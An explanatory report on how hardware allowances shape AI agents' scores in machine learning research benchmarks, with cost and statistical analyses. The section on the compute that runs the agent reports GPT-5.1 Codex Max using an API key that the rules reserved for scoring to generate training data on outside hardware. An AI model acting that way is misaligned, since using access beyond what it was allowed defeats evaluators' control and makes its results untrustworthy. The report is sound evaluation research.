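# How GPU and hardware allowances affect AI agents' scores in machine learning research evaluations

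## What is a hardware allowance, and how can it change an agent's score?

In this report, an AI agent is a language model that runs commands on a computer, reads the results and decides what to do next without a person directing each step. Researchers now test agents on machine learning research, with tasks such as training an image classifier or improving a small language model. These tasks consist largely of running experiments, so the researchers also have to give the agent hardware, which ranges from a machine with no graphics processor (GPU) to a cluster with sixteen or more GPUs.

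A hardware allowance is the accelerators, processors and memory that an agent may use during an evaluation, and how long it may use them. It matters because people read the scores as facts about the agent. In *MLE-bench*, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) turned 75 past competitions from the data science site Kaggle into a test for agents, and suggested it as a measure of autonomy for the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. People who use a score that way need to know whether more powerful hardware would have raised it.

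### One run from start to finish

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) includes a condensed log of a run that has all the usual parts. The agent was Claude Opus 4.5 running in Claude Code, its scaffold (the program that supplies the model with tools and prompts). Its task was to train Gemma-3-4B, a language model with about four billion parameters that had only been pre-trained, to score higher on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions. The agent started with one H100 GPU and internet access, but no starter code or training data. It had to stop after ten hours of elapsed time, its wall-clock limit.

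The agent checked the clock and the GPU, then tried the untrained model on 20 problems, none of which it solved. The agent searched the web for training data, wrote a training script with a filter to keep HumanEval problems out, and started training on 203,178 examples. After 5 hours 43 minutes, the command timed out with the job 38% done and the progress bar showing nine hours to go. The agent had just under four hours left. It cut the data to 20,000 examples, trained again and fixed a missing configuration file, and the model scored 28.7% on 150 problems. With 48 minutes left, the agent started one more run, on 30,000 examples, and that model scored 37.3%.

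After an agent submits its model, Rank and colleagues score that model on the target test. Another language model checks the agent's work for cheating, and a flagged run gets the untrained model's score instead.

Other evaluations use different starting points, time limits and scoring methods. *1GC-7RC* (Kampa, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a working training script to improve and one A100, an older Nvidia chip, for 40 to 120 minutes. A watchdog process stops the agent at the limit, with 30 seconds' grace. The harness then picks the best model the agent saved and scores it with a script that the agent is not allowed to edit. In MLE-bench, the agent has 24 hours to produce a file of predictions, which earns a medal if it would have placed high enough on the original Kaggle leaderboard.

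The hardware and the agent both explain the lost training run in the HumanEval example. The whole job would have taken about 14 hours 40 minutes on that GPU, so it could never have fitted into ten hours. On a GPU twice as fast, it would have taken a little over seven hours and fitted, leaving aside the time-out on the command. But a careful engineer would have timed a few hundred steps before committing more than half the day to the run.

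### GPUs, memory and speed

A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a chip that does thousands of arithmetic operations at once, as training a neural network requires. Such chips are also called accelerators, a general term that in these evaluations nearly always means Nvidia GPUs. GPU memory is beside the chip, separate from the computer's main memory, and memory bandwidth is the rate at which data move between GPU memory and the chip. Manufacturers quote arithmetic speed in teraFLOPS, or trillions of operations per second, for a given number format. BF16, a 16-bit format, is a common choice for training.

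Four GPUs come up often:

| GPU | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Peak BF16 speed (dense) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A10 | 24 GB | 0.6 TB/s | 125 teraFLOPS |
| H100 | 80 GB | about 3.4 TB/s | about 989 teraFLOPS |
| H200 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 989 teraFLOPS |
| GB300, per GPU | 278 GB usable | 8 TB/s | about 2,500 teraFLOPS |

The A10 numbers are from NVIDIA. The headline speeds on NVIDIA's sheets for newer chips assume sparsity, meaning that half the values in a matrix are zeros in a fixed pattern that the chip can skip. Ordinary training does not meet that condition. NVIDIA lists the H200 at 1,979 teraFLOPS with sparsity, while SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM* gives 989 without it. NVIDIA rates a rack of 72 GB300 GPUs at 360 petaFLOPS with sparsity, so the table's figure is half of one GPU's share. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Unveils Blackwell Ultra GB300 Amped With 288GB Of HBM3e* gives the GB300's nominal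 memory as 288 GB, and SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* lists 278 GB as usable.

Real training code runs below a GPU's peak speed, by varying amounts. The H100 and H200 have the same peak arithmetic speed, but SkyPilot, whose software launches jobs on cloud GPUs, measured about 283 milliseconds per training step on an H100 and 263 on an H200. The H200 was probably faster because it has higher memory bandwidth.

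A GPU-hour is one GPU used for one hour. Eight GPUs for three hours and one GPU for a day both come to 24 GPU-hours, but they are not equivalent for the agent. A task in *ComputeWise* (Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues, 2026) consists of forty evaluations that each run on a single GPU and need 36.1 GPU-hours in all. Four GPUs can finish them in about nine hours. Forty GPUs would finish less than an hour sooner, because the longest evaluation alone takes 8.1 hours.

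Utilisation is the share of time a GPU is busy, whether or not the work is useful. In another ComputeWise task, Claude Opus 5.5 had to decide which of nine optimisers (the rules that update a model's weights during training) to adopt. It had four simulated GPUs, which replay the timing and results of real recorded runs. Opus launched all fifty training runs on offer and answered correctly after 19.0 hours, with the GPUs busy 93% of the time. But eight of the nine optimisers could be ruled out within their first half hour of training, and a schedule that drops each of them at that point takes 4.0 hours.

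### Four ways hardware affects a score

A hardware allowance most directly limits model size, because an agent cannot train a model that does not fit in GPU memory. A common training setup (the Adam optimiser with mixed 16-bit and 32-bit numbers) takes about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, their gradients and the optimiser's running averages. A four-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 64 GB before it processes any data, which fits on an H100 with little room to spare but does not fit on an A10.

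An agent that knows how to save memory can partly get around the GPU's limit. LoRA freezes the original model and trains a small set of added weights, and QLoRA also compresses the frozen part to 4 bits per weight. Rank and colleagues found that Kimi K2.5 used QLoRA in over half of its training scripts, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro trained all the weights in about two thirds of cases, all on the same 80 GB GPU. Main memory can run out too. The agents that Chan and colleagues tested in 2024 sometimes overloaded the disk or the 440 GB of RAM, which killed the process and ended the run early. More memory might have saved some of those runs, as might checking the size of the dataset first.

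Hardware also sets experiment throughput, the number of experiments an agent completes per hour. Suppose that each experiment takes 5 minutes of training plus 1 minute of overhead, in which the agent reads the last result, edits the code and starts the next job. These are roughly SkyPilot's figures for a single GPU. Then:

experiments per hour = number of GPUs in use × 60 ÷ (training minutes ÷ relative speed + overhead minutes)

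One GPU completes 60 ÷ 6 = 10 experiments an hour. A GPU twice as fast cuts training from 5 minutes to 2.5 but leaves the 1-minute overhead unchanged, so it completes 60 ÷ 3.5, or about 17. Overhead takes up a larger share of each experiment as training gets shorter, so a GPU ten times as fast would complete 40 an hour, not 100. Adding a second GPU of the original speed raises throughput to 20 if the agent runs experiments on both at once, but throughput stays at 10 if the agent uses only one.

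The formula predicts 160 experiments an hour for sixteen GPUs, but it optimistically assumes that jobs on different GPUs never wait for one another or for the agent. SkyPilot gave Claude Code sixteen GPUs and reported about 90 experiments an hour. About 700 of the roughly 910 experiments submitted over eight hours returned valid results.

Agents that run more experiments don't necessarily score higher. Across the seven agents in 1GC-7RC, those that launched more training scripts tended to score lower. Qwen 3.6+ launched as many as 36 in one attempt, all of which converged on the same architecture, and had the lowest overall score. Claude Opus 4.7 typically launched five to eight per task and had the highest. Every agent had the same GPU, so this pattern reflects differences between agents. It doesn't show how extra experiments would affect any one agent's score.

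The same minutes and GPUs also limit how large the final training run can be, in model size, data or number of steps. SkyPilot's experiment used a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an agent repeatedly edits the training script of a small language model, and every training run lasts exactly five minutes. A faster chip therefore allows more training steps in each run, rather than more runs as in the worked example. SkyPilot's agent found that a model twice as wide as the default scored best, although it completed only about 1,060 steps in five minutes on an H100, against 1,450 for the smaller model. An even wider model scored worse because it completed too few steps to make use of its size, so the best width depends partly on the chip.

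Hardware also affects the score. SkyPilot's cluster had thirteen H100s and three H200s. The score was bits per byte on unseen text, where lower is better, and identical code scored about 0.005 lower on the H200s. That gap is larger than the agent's gain from its last 490 or so experiments, and the whole night of work only moved the score from 1.003 to 0.974. Hardware could also change how candidates ranked, since one learning-rate setting sometimes beat its rival on the H100s but consistently lost on the H200s. Karpathy (2026) had warned in *autoresearch* that the fixed five minutes make one person's experiments comparable with each other, but not results from different computing platforms.

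How much a bigger final run would add depends on the goal. Rank and colleagues compared their agents' models with the official instruction-tuned versions, whose makers typically spend thousands of GPU-hours where the agent has ten. The best agent averaged 23.2% across the seven tests and the official models 51.1%. That gap mixes compute with skill, and nothing in the comparison separates the two. But on a test of function calling, an agent brought Gemma-3-4B to 89% against the official version's 67%, so ten GPU-hours were enough for a narrow target. (The official models have to be good at everything else too.)

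Finally, some evaluations grade agents on speed. Rank and colleagues mention AlgoTune, in which language models try to make numerical programs run faster, and the NanoGPT Speedrunning Benchmark, in which agents try to shorten the training of a small language model. The same program finishes sooner on a faster chip, so hardware can improve a score with no contribution from the agent. Dividing by the time of a reference program on the same machine removes most, but not all, of this effect, because some optimisations help on one chip but not on another. Pakhomov and colleagues divide the agent's time to a correct answer by the time of a careful schedule on the same GPUs, which gave Opus a score of 4.8 for its 19 hours. Their simulated GPUs also replay every job at its recorded speed, so no agent gets a faster machine than another.

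### The compute that runs the agent itself

The hardware allowance covers the compute that the agent's experiments use. The agent's language model also runs on accelerators, but these are normally in the model developer's data centre, and the evaluators pay for their use by the token, a fragment of text that the model reads or writes. This inference compute has a separate budget. Doubling the GPUs in the agent's machine does not speed up the model or improve its reasoning.

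GPU time can cost far more than tokens. Opus's 19-hour run in ComputeWise used about $2 of tokens and about $520 of GPU time. That is an expensive rate of nearly $7 per GPU-hour, but even at the roughly $2 that SkyPilot assumes for an H100, the GPU time would have cost about $150. SkyPilot's own session cost about $9 in tokens and $260 in GPU time.

Tokens can cost about as much as GPUs when an agent uses a single GPU and a model that generates many tokens, so Pakhomov and colleagues' conclusion that tokens cost almost nothing next to the GPUs does not hold everywhere. In PostTrainBench, the GPU bill for all 28 combinations of model and test comes to at most about $840. Token bills ranged from under $35 for several agents to $600–750 for Claude Opus 4.6 and about $910 for Qwen3 Max.

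Inference compute can change an agent's score even when the hardware allowance stays fixed. When Rank and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT-5.3 Codex from medium to high on the same single H100, it used 2.8 times as many tokens and its average score rose from 13.8% to 17.8%. Time the agent spends thinking also counts toward the ten-hour wall-clock limit, leaving less time for training.

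An agent can use inference to get around its allowance. PostTrainBench sometimes gives agents an OpenAI API key because its scoring script needs one, and the rules forbid them to use it for anything else. After hours of failed training runs, GPT-5.1 Codex Max used the key to generate training data on hardware outside its allowance.

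## How much hardware do the main evaluations provide, and why do they differ?

The main evaluations allow from under one GPU-hour to several hundred for a single attempt at a task, and the kinds of work differ considerably. *RE-Bench* (2024) consists of seven research engineering problems from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. In *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026), the agent gets the code and data behind a recent paper, without the paper's own method, and tries to beat the older methods. In AGENT4SCI, the test introduced in *Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026), the agent starts with the best published model for one of 25 scientific tasks, such as forecasting carbon or designing RNA, and tries to build a better one. In *Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), agents try to build six parts of the software used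 to develop AI agents. In PreTrainBench, agents pre-train language models.

| Evaluation | Accelerators | Wall-clock limit | GPU-hours per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1GC-7RC | 1 A100 | 40–120 minutes | 0.7–2 |
| PostTrainBench | 1 H100 | 10 hours | 10 |
| ResearchGym | 1 GPU with at least 12 GB | 12–24 hours | 12–24 |
| MLE-bench | 1 A10 (24 GB) | 24 hours | 24 |
| RE-Bench | 1–6 H100s | 8 hours for human experts; varies for agents | 8–48 in 8 hours |
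| Singularity-Bench, agent harness | 1 GB300 | 6 hours | 6 |
| Singularity-Bench, three training tasks and one serving task | 4 GB300s | 12 hours | 48 |
| Singularity-Bench, cluster scheduling | 16 GB300s | 4 hours | 64 |
| AGENT4SCI | 8 H200s | 12 hours | 96 |
| PreTrainBench | 16 H100s | 24 hours | 384 |

The last column shows the most an agent could use. It understates the differences because some chips are faster than others. Based on peak arithmetic speed, MLE-bench's 24 hours on an A10 equal about three hours on an H100, while 48 hours on GB300s equal about 120 H100 hours.

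Even within one suite, the number of experiments that fit in a fixed allowance varies widely by task. Zhong and colleagues give the agent 96 GPU-hours per run. For a task on the octane ratings of fuels, training the published model takes one minute on an H200, so the allowance would be enough to train it 5,760 times. For a task on classifying short-lived astronomical events, training each model takes 4.5 hours and the official score is an average over five trained models, so the allowance is enough for only four full evaluations.

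Agents tended to gain less on the slow tasks. On five of the 20 benchmarks, a full evaluation takes nine GPU-hours or more, and on four of those five the best agent improved the published result by less than 5%. That happened on only two of the other 15. This is only weak evidence that 96 GPU-hours were too few for slow tasks, because the benchmarks also differ in how much room they leave for improvement, and a 5% gain doesn't mean the same thing on every metric.

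### MLE-bench's default machine

Chan and colleagues run each attempt on a machine with one A10 GPU, 36 virtual CPUs, 440 GB of RAM and about 4 TB of disk.

The medal thresholds are based on the results of human contestants, who worked with different resources from the agents. Kaggle gives its users access to a 16 GB P100, an older GPU with less memory than the A10, but many contestants also use their own hardware, and they often have weeks or months to work. A medal therefore doesn't mean that an agent beat them under equal conditions.

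Other developers may also run MLE-bench on different machines. Chan and colleagues only ask them to report the hardware and running time along with the model and scaffold, so two published scores may come from quite different allowances. (When they varied the GPUs themselves, GPT-4o's score barely moved.)

### RE-Bench: people and agents on the same machines

METR designed RE-Bench to compare agents directly with human experts. Each of its seven problems, called environments, comes with a starting solution, a scoring rule and a machine with one to six H100s. Garikaparthi and colleagues list RE-Bench at 640 GB of GPU memory, which would be eight H100s, more than any environment uses.

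The environments need GPUs for different reasons. In the table below, loss measures a model's error in predicting text, so lower is better.

| Environment | What the GPUs do | Starting result | METR's reference solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimise LLM Foundry | Run a fine-tuning script that the agent has to speed up | 272 seconds | 94 seconds |
| Optimise a kernel | Run a small GPU program that computes running totals, also for speed | 4.76 milliseconds | 1.6 milliseconds |
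| Fix embedding | Retrain a language model with scrambled token representations | Loss of 10.5 | Loss of 2.8 |
| Restricted architecture | Train a text model built without division or exponentiation | Loss of 7.64 | Loss of 4.6 |
| Scaling law | Train many small models, to predict the best settings for a larger one | Score of 0.24 | Score of 0.84 |
| Fine-tune GPT-2 | Turn a small language model into a chatbot by reinforcement learning | 54% win rate | 85% win rate |
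| Rust scaffolding | Very little, since the agent's job is to write prompts and code around GPT-3.5, which OpenAI hosts | 0% of problems solved | 13% solved |

In the first two environments, the score is a running time measured on the GPU, so it depends on which GPU is used. In the next two, faster or additional GPUs would let the agent train for more steps before time runs out.

The scaling-law environment is different because a cap on experiment size limits the agent more than the hardware does. The agent must predict the best model size for a training run of 5 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, using only experiments of up to 10¹⁶ operations each. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed, which is optimistic for small models, would finish the largest permitted experiment in about 25 seconds and the forbidden large run in about 21 minutes. Extra GPUs can therefore help only by running more small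 experiments at once.

METR puts the environments on a common scale as follows:

normalised score = (agent's score − starting score) ÷ (reference score − starting score)

The starting solution gets 0 and METR's reference solution gets 1. For running times, the score is the logarithm of the time. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that the model cut the LLM Foundry script's running time to 47 seconds, half that of the reference solution. That comes to about 1.65 on METR's scale.

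By the same arithmetic, the untouched starting script would finish in 136 seconds and score 0.65 on a machine twice as fast, so the people and agents had to use the same machines. Smaller differences in speed also affect the score. Google DeepMind gives the starting time as 300 seconds and METR gives 272, a difference equal to about 0.09 on the normalised scale. Google DeepMind may have rounded the number or used a slightly slower machine.

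Wijk and colleagues introduced RE-Bench in 2024 and collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts. The experts scored above zero in 82% of the attempts and matched or beat the reference solution in 24%. So the machines and the eight hours were enough for good results, though most attempts didn't achieve them.

How the agents compared with the experts depended heavily on the time budget. With two hours per environment, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the best agent. The 32 hours were split into separate attempts, and only the best attempt counted. The experts had four eight-hour attempts, while the agents had a larger number of shorter ones.

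Wijk and colleagues varied the time and left the number of GPUs in each environment fixed, so their results can't separate the effect of hardware from the other effects of extra time. Thirty-two hours on a machine involve sixteen times as many GPU-hours as two, but they also allow more time to think and more independent chances at a good idea. When the hours are split into short attempts, no single training run gets any longer. Comparing the one-GPU environments with the six-GPU environments doesn't help either, because the problems are different.

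Agents have improved a great deal since then. Google DeepMind runs five of the seven environments, according to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), leaving out GPT-2 and Rust because they need internet access. Its agents make 24 attempts of two hours each. To simulate a 32-hour budget, the company repeatedly draws 16 of the 24 at random and takes the best score in each draw. In the scaling-law environment it uses the average instead, because an agent can't see its score there and so couldn't pick its best attempt. By February 2026, Google DeepMind had reported averages of 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro and 1.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both are above METR's reference solutions but below the company's alert threshold for automated AI research.

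Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* uses a stricter measure, the share of individual runs marked as successes in METR's logs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), one of the strongest agents in the original experiments, succeeded in 9% of runs. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 62% and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 97%. Gemini 3 Pro reached only 35% despite its average of 1.04, because the success rate counts every failure, while the average uses the best of sixteen attempts and so hides most of them.

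A pass rate of 97% also leaves almost no room for better hardware to raise the score. Testing whether GPUs matter for agents at least as strong as Opus 4.6 would require RE-Bench's continuous scores or harder problems.

### What a run costs

GPU rental prices vary a lot between chips. In March 2026, the GPU rental company Spheron listed an L40S with 48 GB of memory from about $0.72 an hour, an H100 from about $2.50 and an H200 from about $4.54. Rank and colleagues assume $2.50 to $3 an hour for an H100.

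ResearchGym is cheap to run because it has only five tasks, and they would fit on an L40S. AGENT4SCI is expensive because it has 25 tasks and each run uses eight H200s. The table also includes PostTrainBench, which has 28 combinations of model and test. The costs are for GPU rental for one agent that uses its full allowance, assuming one run per task or combination in each pass through the suite.

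| Evaluation | One run | Full suite | Full suite, three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchGym, on an L40S | $9–17 | $43–86 | $130–260 |
| PostTrainBench, on an H100 | $25–30 | $700–840 | $2,100–2,520 |
| AGENT4SCI, on eight H200s | $436 | about $10,900 | about $32,700 |

One PreTrainBench run would cost about $960 at $2.50 per GPU-hour. Running all six Singularity-Bench tasks takes up to 262 GPU-hours, which would cost about $1,190 at H200 prices, and GB300s normally rent for more. Checking the results adds to that cost. In one task, for example, the agent trains a model on data it chooses, and every submitted model then goes through another five hours of reinforcement learning.

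MLE-bench uses a modest machine but has many tasks. One pass through them takes up to 1,800 GPU-hours, and Chan and colleagues normally run three passes per agent. Each extra dollar in the machine's hourly price can therefore add $5,400 to the bill for one agent. For people who can't afford this, they suggest running only the 22 easiest competitions, which takes 528 GPU-hours per pass. Tokens add to the bill too. o1-preview used an average of 127.5 million input tokens and 15 million output tokens per pass.

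Comparing many agents multiplies the GPU time and cost. Rank and colleagues report results for 22 combinations of model and scaffold, ten with three runs per task and the rest with one. These runs take up to 11,760 GPU-hours, or roughly $29,000 to $35,000.

### Bigger machines or more repeats

Evaluators with a fixed budget have to choose between giving each run more hardware and doing more runs. Repeats matter because an agent's scores can vary widely between runs. GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged 30.8% on PostTrainBench's function-calling test, with a standard deviation of 50.8 percentage points across runs, so a single run is a poor guide to its average on that test. Averages over all seven tests vary less, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points for this agent.

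Measuring a score precisely on MLE-bench can take a lot of GPU time. Chan and colleagues ran GPT-4o through all 75 competitions 36 times, which allowed it up to 64,800 GPU-hours, and measured a medal rate of 8.7% with a standard error of 0.5 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got three passes and scored 7.6%, with a standard error of 1.8 points. These results don't establish which model is better, and GPT-4o's 33 additional passes don't help much because most of the uncertainty is in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score.

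An evaluator could use the GPU time of three AGENT4SCI passes on eight H200s to make 24 passes on one H200. Each run would allow fewer experiments, but the average scores would be much more precise. Repeated runs are more useful for ranking agents, while a larger machine is more useful for finding out the best an agent can do. Zhong and colleagues chose the larger machine, and they decline to treat their averages as a leaderboard because long runs vary so much.

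### Reproducibility against realism

Garikaparthi and colleagues object to research benchmarks that need around eight H100s, because few other groups can repeat the experiments. To select tasks for their own benchmark, they started with 1,387 papers and kept only those whose experiments run without a GPU or on a single GPU with at most 24 GB of memory, among other requirements. They then chose five by hand, on topics such as continual learning and image retrieval.

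Nothing that involves training a large language model could pass the filter. A small hardware allowance limits the kinds of research an evaluation covers, as well as how much computing an agent can do.

But small tasks make it easier to check that the hardware is sufficient. Garikaparthi and colleagues put each paper's missing method back into their version of the code and got close to the published scores. So when an agent falls short, the evaluators know that a better solution runs in that setting. This doesn't prove that the allowance is generous, because finding a method takes more experiments than running a known one. Their GPT-5 agent improved on the older methods in only one of 15 runs, and its performance levelled off after about nine hours, so more time would probably not have helped.

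Zhou and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, arguing that tests with small models and single GPUs now provide little evidence about whether agents can build complete systems at a realistic scale. They accept that these limits make tests cheaper and more manageable for weak agents, but their own tasks use what they call production hardware.

Some of those tasks have no small version that would test the same skill. In one, the agent writes the software that serves GLM-5.3-Flash, a language model with 320 billion parameters, to many users at once. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 320 GB. That is more than one GB300 can hold, and it would fill four H100s, leaving no space for the users' conversations. In another task, the agent has to share 16 GPUs among 28 models, a scheduling problem that hardly exists on one GPU.

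The argument is weaker for pre-training, where the agent may choose any model size. The task would still make sense on a single H100 with a smaller model, though four GB300s make the result more like that of a real training run.

I would not expect one allowance to settle this disagreement, because the two groups want different things from a score.

ResearchGym's scores are ones that a university group can check, and Singularity-Bench's are closer to the work of an AI company.

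### Equal hardware for the human baseline

Many of these evaluations score agents relative to human work, but some make fairer comparisons than others. RE-Bench is the fairest because it gives agents and humans the same problem, machine and number of hours. PostTrainBench is the least fair because it compares agents' work with official models that took thousands of GPU-hours to tune.

AGENT4SCI gives agents an advantage by providing eight H200 GPUs, even though Zhong and colleagues adapted every published model to train on one. Claude Opus 4.6 improved on the published results by 10.4% on average, mostly through routine engineering such as tuning learning rates and enlarging models. Some of that gain may come from having the computing power to try many variants, which the original researchers may or may not have had.

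Zhou and colleagues run the human-built systems on the same hardware as the agents' systems. Claude Opus 5.5, working in Claude Code, matched or beat the human-built system on all six tasks, but people had designed most of those systems for other conditions. The reinforcement learning baseline is a published recipe for eight H200s, which the evaluators moved to four GB300s and limited to 12 hours. For pre-training, they tried two published recipes for 12 hours each and kept the better one.

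The agent, by contrast, could use its whole allowance to tailor a system to that machine, time limit and scoring rule. Its win shows that it can beat a good existing recipe under those conditions. A team of experts with the same 12 hours and goal might also have beaten the recipe, but finding out would take an experiment like METR's, in which people attempt the task.

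## What happened when MLE-bench added and removed GPUs?

In 2024, Chan and colleagues ran the same agent on MLE-bench with no GPU, one GPU and two GPUs, and it won medals at about the same rate each time. The agent was GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, running in AIDE, a scaffold that Weco AI built for Kaggle competitions. AIDE has the model write a complete solution as a script, runs the script, and then prompts the model to fix or improve its work until 24 hours have passed.

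Chan and colleagues wanted to know whether their choice of an A10 had affected the scores, and whether agents would adapt to the machine, for example by training smaller models when they had no GPU. They described the available hardware in the agent's prompt.

The medal rate below is the share of attempts that earned at least a bronze medal. In a contest with over 1,000 teams, bronze requires a place in the top 10%. I calculated the differences and intervals from the published rates and standard errors.

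| Machine | Passes through the 75 competitions | Medal rate (± standard error) | Difference from one A10 | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No GPU | 3 | 9.1 ± 1.0% | +0.4 points | −1.8 to +2.6 |
| One A10 (standard) | 36 | 8.7 ± 0.5% | | |
| Two A10s | 3 | 10.2 ± 2.0% | +1.5 points | −2.5 to +5.5 |

Chan and colleagues called the result surprising. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own AI engineering benchmark gives o1-preview top marks* reported that additional GPU power had "little impact on performance". That describes the averages fairly, but three passes with two GPUs are too few to show that the impact was small.

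### How large an effect could the experiment have missed?

For two GPUs, the standard error of the difference is √(2.0² + 0.5²), or about 2.1 points, so the 95% interval extends about 4 points on either side of the 1.5-point difference. A true gain of 5.5 points, at the top of the interval, would raise the medal rate from 8.7% to 14.2%, or 63% more medals. The interval also includes a loss of more than a quarter of the medals.

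The narrower interval for the machine without a GPU is probably too precise. It suggests that removing the GPU lowered the score by at most 1.8 points, or about a fifth of the medals. But a standard error of 0.5 points over 36 passes implies that single passes typically vary by about 3 points, so an average of three passes should have a standard error of about 1.7. The three passes without a GPU happened to land closer together than that. Assuming the same 3-point spread on every machine, the interval widens to −3.1 to +3.9 without a GPU and −2.0 to +5.0 with two GPUs. Over a third of the medals could then have been lost by removing the GPU.

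The scores vary this much because medals were rare. GPT-4o won six or seven per pass, and each extra medal adds 1.3 points to that pass's score. With two GPUs, it won about 23 medals in three passes, compared with the 19 or 20 expected from its rate on the standard hardware.

An experiment with three passes on one side and 36 on the other has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference is at least about five points. Running 36 passes with two GPUs as well would lower that threshold to two points but take up to 129,600 GPU-hours.

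In the benchmark's code repository, Chan and colleagues warn that cutting the time or hardware risks lowering an agent's performance, and they cite this experiment as one reason. The average without a GPU didn't fall, but the interval is wide enough that the warning is still sensible.

### Why didn't the second GPU help?

The agent probably never used the second GPU. Chan and colleagues read several logs from the two-GPU runs and found no attempt to use it. Ordinary training code runs on one GPU unless the programmer explicitly splits the work, and AIDE runs one script at a time, so GPT-4o would have had to write multi-GPU code to use both.

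Several logs are a small sample of about 225 attempts. If Chan and colleagues read ten, for example, GPT-4o could have used both GPUs in up to a quarter of its attempts without doing so in any of those ten.

If GPT-4o ignored the second GPU every time, though, the two-GPU runs were effectively three more runs on the standard machine. The average of three such runs would fall between about 5.3% and 12.1% in 95 cases out of 100, and the two-GPU average of 10.2% is well inside that range. On this reading, the experiment shows that GPT-4o didn't use a second GPU when it had one, but gives very little evidence of how much a second GPU would help an agent that did.

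The AIDE scaffold's limit on solutions may also have contributed. AIDE stops after 500 solutions, even if there is time left. (The paper's main text gives this number, but its table of settings gives 2,000.) An agent whose scripts average less than about three minutes each would reach 500 within the 24 hours, and better hardware would only make it stop sooner. This could have happened on competitions with small datasets, but Chan and colleagues don't report how often it did.

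### Why did GPT-4o manage without a GPU?

A likely reason the agent did equally well without a GPU is that many of the competitions it could win didn't need one. Ignoring a second GPU can't explain that result. The paper gives only overall medal rates for the no-GPU and two-GPU runs, so the evidence that many of these competitions didn't need a GPU comes from the standard machine.

Chan and colleagues sort the competitions by how long an experienced engineer would need to produce a sensible solution, not counting training time. Low competitions take under two hours, Medium competitions take two to ten hours, and High competitions take more than ten.

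| Complexity | Competitions | GPT-4o's medal rate, one A10 | Medals per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 22 | 18.6% | 4.1 |
| Medium | 38 | 3.1% | 1.2 |
| High | 15 | 8.2% | 1.2 |

63% of its medals came from the Low-complexity competitions, which make up 29% of the benchmark. Most of these have little data to process. Chan and colleagues list 17 of the 22 datasets at under one gigabyte. High-complexity competitions don't always require heavy computing either. One, on how mRNA vaccines degrade, had only 2,400 training samples.

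The results by problem type are consistent with this. GPT-4o won medals in 19% of attempts on tabular data, where people often fit large numbers of decision trees, a method that works well on ordinary processors. It won none in image segmentation, object detection, video classification or fine-tuning large language models. A GPU matters most for these problems, but removing it couldn't lower GPT-4o's medal rate on them because the rate was already zero.

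This explanation is incomplete, because GPT-4o also won medals in 9% of attempts at image classification and 20% at audio classification, where neural networks are the usual approach and a GPU speeds them up considerably. If it lost some of those medals without a GPU, it must have gained others by luck. Results for each competition on the no-GPU machine would show whether this happened.

Later work confirms that some medals are possible without a GPU. *Diversity over Scale* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) ran the 22 Low competitions on a laptop with eight processor cores, 16 GB of memory and no GPU. The models repeatedly rewrote a program and kept the best version. Llama 3.3 70B won medals in two competitions, a team of five small models in four, and Qwen 3.5 122B-A10B in six. GPT-4o with an A10 GPU won medals in an average of 4.1.

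The comparison with GPT-4o is rough. Nananukul and Kejriwal scored every program with MLE-bench's own grader on a practice split of the training data, which is probably a more reliable guide than the validation scores GPT-4o calculated for itself. They also ran each setup only once per competition and had no version with a GPU, so nobody knows how many medals a GPU would have added.

Even without its GPU, the 2024 machine was much more powerful than a laptop, because it kept all 36 virtual CPUs and 440 GB of RAM. A single script could run on it for up to nine hours, which is enough to train many decision-tree models or a modest neural network. The experiment only removed the GPU from a large server, and a small machine might have given a different result.

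### How many failures were invalid submissions?

GPT-4o also failed in ways that a GPU can't fix. On the standard machine, its attempts ended as follows:

| Outcome | Share of attempts |
|---|---|
| No submission | 29.3% |
| Invalid submission | 15.8% |
| Valid, but not above the median human team | 40.5% |
| Above the median, but no medal | 5.7% |
| Medal | 8.7% |

Missing and invalid submissions make up about half of the failures, and extra computing power doesn't fix a file with the wrong columns. The agents could check a file's format any number of times, and their prompts encouraged them to, but they didn't always do so.

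Some submissions may have been missing because of the hardware, since a slow script can reach the nine-hour limit before it writes any predictions. Removing the GPU would make that more common, but Chan and colleagues don't report how many submissions were valid on the other two machines, so I can't tell whether it did.

The other half of the failures were valid submissions that weren't good enough. Better hardware could in principle have helped with these, but other agents did much better on the same machine. Replacing GPT-4o with OpenAI's o1-preview in AIDE raised the medal rate to 16.9%. A year later, the agent in *Operand Quant* (2025) reached 39.6% on the standard machine in the standard 24 hours. One A10 was therefore enough to win at least four times as many medals as GPT-4o did.

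The choice of scaffold also affected scores. GPT-4o won medals in 4.4% of attempts with OpenHands and 0.8% with MLAB, two general-purpose scaffolds that often ended their runs early, sometimes within minutes. Switching from OpenHands to AIDE raised the medal rate by 4.3 percentage points, nearly three times the difference between one GPU and two.

### More time and more attempts

Chan and colleagues also gave GPT-4o 100 hours per competition instead of 24, and its medal rate rose from 8.7% to 11.8%. They raised the limit on solutions from 500 to 5,000 at the same time, so part of the gain may come from the higher limit.

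MLE-bench saved the agent's best solution every hour and graded each one afterwards. The agent won a good share of its medals in the first couple of hours and then added more slowly. The medal count sometimes fell because AIDE picks the best solution imperfectly and could replace a medal-winning solution with a worse one.

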